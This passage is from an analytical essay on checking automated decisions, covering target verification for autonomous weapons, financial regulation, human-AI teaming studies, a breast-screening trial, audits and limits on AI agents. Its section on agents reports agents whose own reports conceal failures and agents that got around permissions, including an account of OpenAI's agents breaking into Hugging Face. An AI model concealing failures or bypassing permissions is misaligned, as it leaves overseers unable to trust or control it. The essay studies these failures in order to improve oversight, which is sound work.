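The duty to verify is most explicit in the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty binding on every state as customary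 law.

"Feasible" makes the duty depend on the circumstances. A headquarters with two days to plan an air strike can compare satellite photographs, intercepted messages and reports from people on the ground, while a soldier under fire may have only what he can see. The treaty places the duty on people but doesn't prevent them from using machines to carry it out. It also doesn't require the sources they compare to be independent of each other.

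The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 shows why that matters. American officers meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but the method they used to locate it from its street address led them to the wrong building. They then checked the location against databases of places that pilots must avoid. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that none of these databases had the embassy's correct address, although it had moved there three years earlier. The target passed several reviews, and the strike killed three Chinese journalists. Checking another database with the old address would not have helped, but someone who had recently visited the embassy could have prevented the attack.

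Autonomous weapons make verification harder because they choose a target after someone has activated them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The operator must therefore do any verification before activating the weapon, and may have only a description of the target.

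This is enough for some descriptions. A ship's defensive gun that fires at anything flying towards the ship at twice the speed of sound is unlikely to hit an airliner, since no airliner in service flies that fast. A description of people is much less reliable. If a weapon searches for groups dressed in khaki and carrying long objects, a commander can test how well it recognises khaki, but he can't verify that the people it finds next week will be soldiers.

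A commander also can't excuse a failure to verify the target by saying that the weapon acted too quickly, if he could have chosen a slower one. The same article of the treaty requires him to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, with a view to avoiding or at least minimising harm to civilians. If two weapons would do the job equally well and only one lets him verify the target, he has a strong legal reason to choose that one.

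### The weapons talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. On 4 September 2026 its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems agreed on elements for a possible international instrument. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari quotes the group's definition, which covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari points out that in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may validate it and a third component may attack, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. If so, nobody may know in advance which component will validate the target, which makes it difficult to find out whether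 that component shares errors with the others.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, sought to secure human control mainly through limits set beforehand. It would have required states to restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. States would also have had to ensure that the weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that it could be deactivated in time or would deactivate itself. The draft called for measures against automation bias, but it did not require a person to verify each target the weapon selected.

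According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, it lost the draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An investigator who can't trace why a weapon attacked a lorry will struggle to establish whether anyone verified the target or could have done so. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, and that the text isn't binding.

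One dispute in the final week was about what people can verify in advance. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a participant's account in Korean, describes delegates arguing over the phrases "the specific group of targets" and "group of specific targets". The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted the second, but the final text uses the first. Staff can verify each target in a group of specific targets, such as twelve particular radar stations, before the launch. A specific group might instead be everyone who fits a profile, and the article warns that farmers carrying tools could fit a profile of armed soldiers.

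Delegates also reversed the order of "human judgement and control", putting control first. Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply merely by fitting the machine with a safety device. But Ireland and Norway secured an additional sentence under which humans must, whatever form control takes, use their judgement to determine which measures the law of war requires and carry out those measures in practice.

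States already disagree about what this commits them to. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye's view that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

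The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument within two years. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus among 128 states. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. It still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, for which advance verification is weakest.

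For now, the existing duty to verify targets applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. The talks have not weakened this duty, but they have not settled how a commander can fulfil it when the weapon has yet to choose the target.

### Doubts among financial regulators

Some financial regulators are sceptical of human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than human review.

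A bank may screen millions of payments a day for fraud, and a person who looked at each one could do little more than click through them. The UK already makes named senior managers answer for particular parts of a bank, and regulators can fine or ban them. A manager whose career is at risk has a strong incentive to pay for tests that measure how often the fraud software freezes the wrong accounts. The EU AI Act also gives banks some latitude, because they can meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

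But accountability works through the manager's fear of being caught, so it depends on someone discovering the errors. It also does little for a customer who can't buy food that evening because the bank froze her account by mistake. She needs someone who can look at the payment, see that it was her rent, and release the money. A British bank may have to provide this anyway, because data-protection law entitles her to human intervention if software alone made a significant decision about her. The regulators' remarks are a reason not to treat a reviewer as proof that a bank's system is safe, but they don't remove the customer's rights.

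### How far each rule goes

None of these rules requires someone to verify every high-risk decision independently. The rules on passenger records and biometric identification come closest, but they apply only to a positive match that may lead the authorities or a company to act against someone. The duty to verify targets also applies before a serious act against particular people or places, but it requires verification only as far as is feasible.

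| Rule | Must a check be possible? | Must someone carry it out? | Independent of what? | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Arguably | Only if the provider's instructions say so | Not stated | Every decision verifiable, though weakly |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Yes | Yes, two people, with exceptions | Probably the other reviewer | Verification of each biometric match |
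| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the person contests the decision | On request, or beforehand if a person is to decide | The system's result | Every decision verifiable |
| EU passenger-records rules | Yes | Yes, for each positive match | Automated processing | Verification of each positive match |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, if the person contests the decision | On request, or beforehand if a person is to decide | The system's recommendation, according to guidance | Every decision verifiable, often only afterwards |
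| US exemption for medical software | Yes, or the device rules apply | No | The software's recommendation | Either verifiable recommendations or a check on the system |
| Duty to verify targets | As far as feasible | As far as feasible | Not stated | Verification of each target, as far as feasible |
| Financial regulators' remarks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A check on the system, with someone accountable |

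The rules that require a check mostly specify who must do it, such as two people or a reviewer who doesn't use automated means. Inspectors can easily enforce these rules by counting signatures. A rule about what the reviewer compares the output with is harder to enforce, and only the European and British data-protection guidelines come close to stating one, by telling reviewers to consider all the relevant data. Those guidelines aren't binding law, so a claimant who relies on them still has to persuade a court that an official who never opened the claimant's payslip wasn't meaningfully involved.

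## Checking the system instead of every decision

Checking every decision can make the decisions worse, which is a better argument for the financial regulators who doubt human review than its cost. In the worked example, the official at the fictional benefits agency corrected 240 of the system's 500 errors. But she also rejected 2% of its correct recommendations, or 190, so her review only reduced the total from 500 errors to 450. If the agency bought a better system that made 50 errors, and she caught 10 of them but still rejected 2% of the correct recommendations, or 199, her review would raise the total from 50 errors to 239.

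Some of those errors are worse than others. If her mistakes mostly send money to people who don't qualify, the agency might accept many of them to prevent ten wrongful refusals. But she also needs 2,500 hours to check all 10,000 claims from the documents, and people who qualify go without the money while they wait.

These problems support the claim that only the system as a whole needs an independent check.

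### Committing in advance to defer

Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that in some situations people should not be able to overrule AI advice. According to Himmelreich, people are bad at deciding when to follow advice because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones. They then trust themselves, so they follow the advice less often in the cases where it would help them most.

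Suppose 1,000 of the agency's claims are difficult but look easy to the official. She would be right on 60% of them and the system on 80%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 440 claims, and the system is right on 320 of these. If she trusts her own judgement each time, she corrects 120 of the system's errors and adds 320 of her own. Telling her to rely on the system for difficult claims wouldn't help, because she doesn't recognise these as difficult.

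Himmelreich proposes that people who know they misjudge difficulty should commit in advance to following the AI. The proposal is modelled on Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. If people don't make this commitment, others may make it for them, as the agency would if it removed the official's power to override.

The comparison is imperfect, because Odysseus was protecting himself from his own weakness, while any harm from the official's commitment falls on the claimant. The agency would still have to be able to answer to her for a wrongful refusal.

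The argument is also about judgement, but many of the official's corrections don't depend on it. If the system used an income of €1,900 and the payslip shows €1,090, she can see the error even if she judges difficulty poorly. The agency could require her to follow the system unless she can name a document that contradicts it. This is close to Lange's rule, which lets people decline to defer when they have evidence the system has plausibly not considered.

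An agency that commits to deferring to a system also needs continuing evidence that the system does better than people on difficult cases. Lange warns that automated authority can reinforce itself until users find it almost impossible to recognise that something has gone wrong. If officials always follow the system, the agency no longer sees the disagreements that might have revealed a new fault. An agency that takes Himmelreich's advice therefore needs more system-level checking than one that doesn't.

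### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap between the combination and the better of the two was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is conventionally considered a small effect.

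The average conceals a large difference. When the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. One set of experiments produced both results with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
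|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. The hotel review task fits Himmelreich's argument well, but always deferring to the AI would have lowered accuracy on the bird task from 90% to 73%.

Later work makes the overall loss look less inevitable, at least for some arrangements. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same experiments and found that, in the few that told people how their decisions had turned out, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, especially if the AI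 also explained its answers. People may therefore have done badly in other experiments partly because they had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

The newest results are less favourable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) report a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents carry out the analysis and update it as new studies appear. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. In those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this association doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

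In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. The results are therefore evidence against the most common form of human review. They are much weaker evidence about an official who checks a figure against a payslip, or who assesses a claimant's hardship while software does the arithmetic. An agency also can't learn from them whether its own officials or system would do better alone, so it has to test both on claims with known answers.

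### Breast screening with fewer second readings

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries don't have enough radiologists. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could show which mammograms need a second reader. It randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

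In the other group in Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software scored each woman's examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, with about a tenth of examinations receiving each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists saw these marks only after looking at the images without them.

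A person still read every mammogram, so the trial tested reducing human checks, not removing them. The second readings it removed were also not fully independent, because in both groups the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that part of Sweden. German screening requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so a German programme might lose more by dropping one.

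The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

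| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that screening found | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the proportion of healthy women recalled for more tests was about the same in both groups. The additional cancers are encouraging but not conclusive by themselves, because screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers.

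The trial gives good evidence that the new method isn't much worse than using two readers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the 12% reduction in interval cancers per woman screened could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

Independent outcome data made this comparison possible. A tumour that the software scored as low-risk could still grow until a woman felt a lump and saw a doctor. For an earlier safety analysis, Lång and colleagues found cancers through the regional cancer registry and patients' records, and confirmed them with pathologists' reports on tissue samples. None of this evidence came from the software's score. If the researchers had instead used the same software to look for missed cancers in the old images,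 it could have missed them again.

The researchers also planned a safety analysis for after 80,000 women had joined. They would continue only if AI-supported screening had found more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it had found 6.1.

The result applies most directly to the conditions of the trial, in which one group of mostly experienced radiologists in Malmö used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version seems better, but a hospital that adopts it can't assume that the trial's results still hold. The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and its final results were published in early 2026, and few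 developers leave their software unchanged for that long.

### Trials, monitoring and audits

The benefits agency could run a similar trial by randomly assigning half its claims to the system alone and half to officials who see the system's recommendation. Specialists would then reassess a sample from both halves without knowing which half each claim came from. If the officials' review made no difference or caused more errors, the agency would have a good reason to end that review.

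After the trial, the agency would need monitoring to notice when something changes. If the share of claims that the system refuses rises from 20% to 26% in a month, the cause might be a fault, or a factory closure might have led more people who don't qualify to apply. Somebody has to check some of the files to find out. Monitoring can also miss a fault that has been there from the start, because the refusal rate never changes.

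A sampled audit can find such faults. Suppose an outside auditor draws 300 decisions at random, compares each with the original documents and finds no errors. If *p* is the true error rate, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this limit. At 15 minutes per decision, the audit takes 75 hours instead of 2,500.

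This is useful evidence, but up to 98 of the 10,000 decisions could still be wrong. Any errors would be among the 9,700 decisions that nobody checked. The agency could truthfully report an error rate below 1% without being able to identify or help the claimants it had wronged.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only half, the upper limit doubles to about 2%. A smaller sample gives a much higher limit. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their automated meta-analysis by reviewing 30 papers at each stage, and even if a review of that size had found no errors, almost 10% of the papers could still have contained them. They describe these reviews as a sanity check. For larger audits, they used a second AI from a different model family, but acknowledge that it may make similar errors.

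Random samples can also miss faults that affect few people, as the example of the testing firm showed. A sample targeted at the affected group is more likely to find them. Suppose the system wrongly refuses half of the claims that contain payslips of an unusual design. An auditor who checked ten randomly chosen claims from that group would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing the fault. But the auditor would first have to suspect that the design causes errors, and the official who opens files every day is one of the people most likely to notice this.

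### Limits set in advance

An agency can also limit the damage from undiscovered errors without knowing in advance what they will be. Suppose it lets software pay up to 100 claims a day on its own, each for no more than €500. A fault can then cost at most €50,000 a day, or €150,000 if it takes three days to discover.

Such limits differ from an audit, though both are alternatives to reviewing each case. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, say that people often confuse control with oversight. In their terms, control happens in advance or in real time. A cap on payments is therefore control, whereas an audit next year would come too late to stop letters sent tomorrow.

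Limits work best for actions that someone can undo. The agency can recover most mistaken payments, but a cap of 100 refusals a day would still let software wrongly refuse 100 people before anyone noticed.

### Agents that act faster than people can review

AI agents make it harder to check each decision because a single task can involve hundreds of actions. Mitchell and colleagues report that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. They also describe experienced developers taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Reading an agent's own report can't replace watching the agent, because some reports conceal failures.

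In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Like the agreement rate for VioGén, this figure doesn't show whether people refused in the right cases. Developers could find out by planting harmful requests in a test environment and counting how many of them users approve.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that even thorough testing beforehand is not enough, because developers build agents to work out their own steps and nobody can list all the ways in which an agent might fail. Testing long sequences of actions is also expensive. They conclude that people must supervise agents while they work. To make this easier, they want developers to build in pauses at important moments and employers to rotate supervisors before their attention fades.

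Limits on what an agent can do without approval let reviewers save their attention for the actions that need it. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to assess each one. Reviewing them all would take five hours. If only 30 of the actions are hard to undo, reviewing those takes 15 minutes. The agent could read files and edit copies freely, but would have to wait for approval before it deleted an original, spent money or sent anything outside the organisation.

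Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do alone: how serious the consequences are, whether someone can reverse them, how urgent the action is, whether anyone can verify it, and whether an attacker might exploit it. Using several criteria is sensible because an action can look easier to reverse than it is. For example, an agent's change to one database entry is easy to undo unless ten other programs use that entry before anyone notices the change.

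Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people who oversee agents need constraints and permissions set beforehand, monitoring during the work, and audits afterward. It considers each necessary but limited. Permissions, for example, give no protection if an agent gets around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

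### When a check on the system is enough

A system-level check can most safely replace a case-level one if:

- outcomes become known from a source other than the system, so that someone can count its errors;
- the institution can reverse errors, or at least compensate for them in time;
- the software, the rules and the people affected stay much the same between checks;
- anyone affected can appeal to a person who has access to the evidence.

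Breast screening doesn't fully meet the second condition, because a cancer found two years late may be harder to treat. The change was still reasonable, since the trial had measured what happens without most second readings, and one radiologist continued to read every mammogram. Irreversible errors are a weaker reason for case-level checks if those checks would rarely have prevented them.

Sentencing fails the first condition. Suppose a risk tool classes 300 of 1,000 defendants as likely to reoffend, and judges imprison all of them and release the rest. The courts later learn how many of the other 700 reoffended, but they never learn how many of the 300 would not have reoffended if released. Their records would look the same even if half of the 300 would not have. Courts also cannot give back a year spent in prison, and an appeal may take months.

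A judge should still check the facts behind the score, but, as with the Durham police tool, nothing in the file can confirm the prediction. Only tests over many cases can show whether the tool predicts well. These tests need data on similar people whom judges released. Where no such data exist, the tool's accuracy is unknown for the people it affects most.

Targeting usually fails all four conditions. After a strike, a commander may never find out who was killed. The enemy can change its clothing or vehicles as soon as it learns how a weapon identifies targets, so earlier tests may no longer apply. People who have been killed can't appeal. Trials can show that a weapon is too unreliable to use, but a good result doesn't replace verifying the target. A ship's defensive gun is a partial exception, because there is no time to verify an incoming missile and the limits on what the gun may fire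 at can be very narrow.

In the benefits agency, a sampled audit and a cap are probably enough for payments but not for refusals. Later tax records show whether someone was entitled to a payment, and the agency can recover a mistaken one in instalments. But if a wrongly refused claimant gives up, the agency gets no sign that it made a mistake. If she appeals and wins, the back pay may arrive after she has lost her home.

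The agency could change some of this by reassessing a random sample of refusals every month to find errors nobody had complained about. It could also make appeals simple and keep paying existing claimants until their appeals are decided. With these protections, it could reasonably let software refuse a €20 winter supplement, but somebody should still open the payslip before the agency stops the money that pays a claimant's rent.
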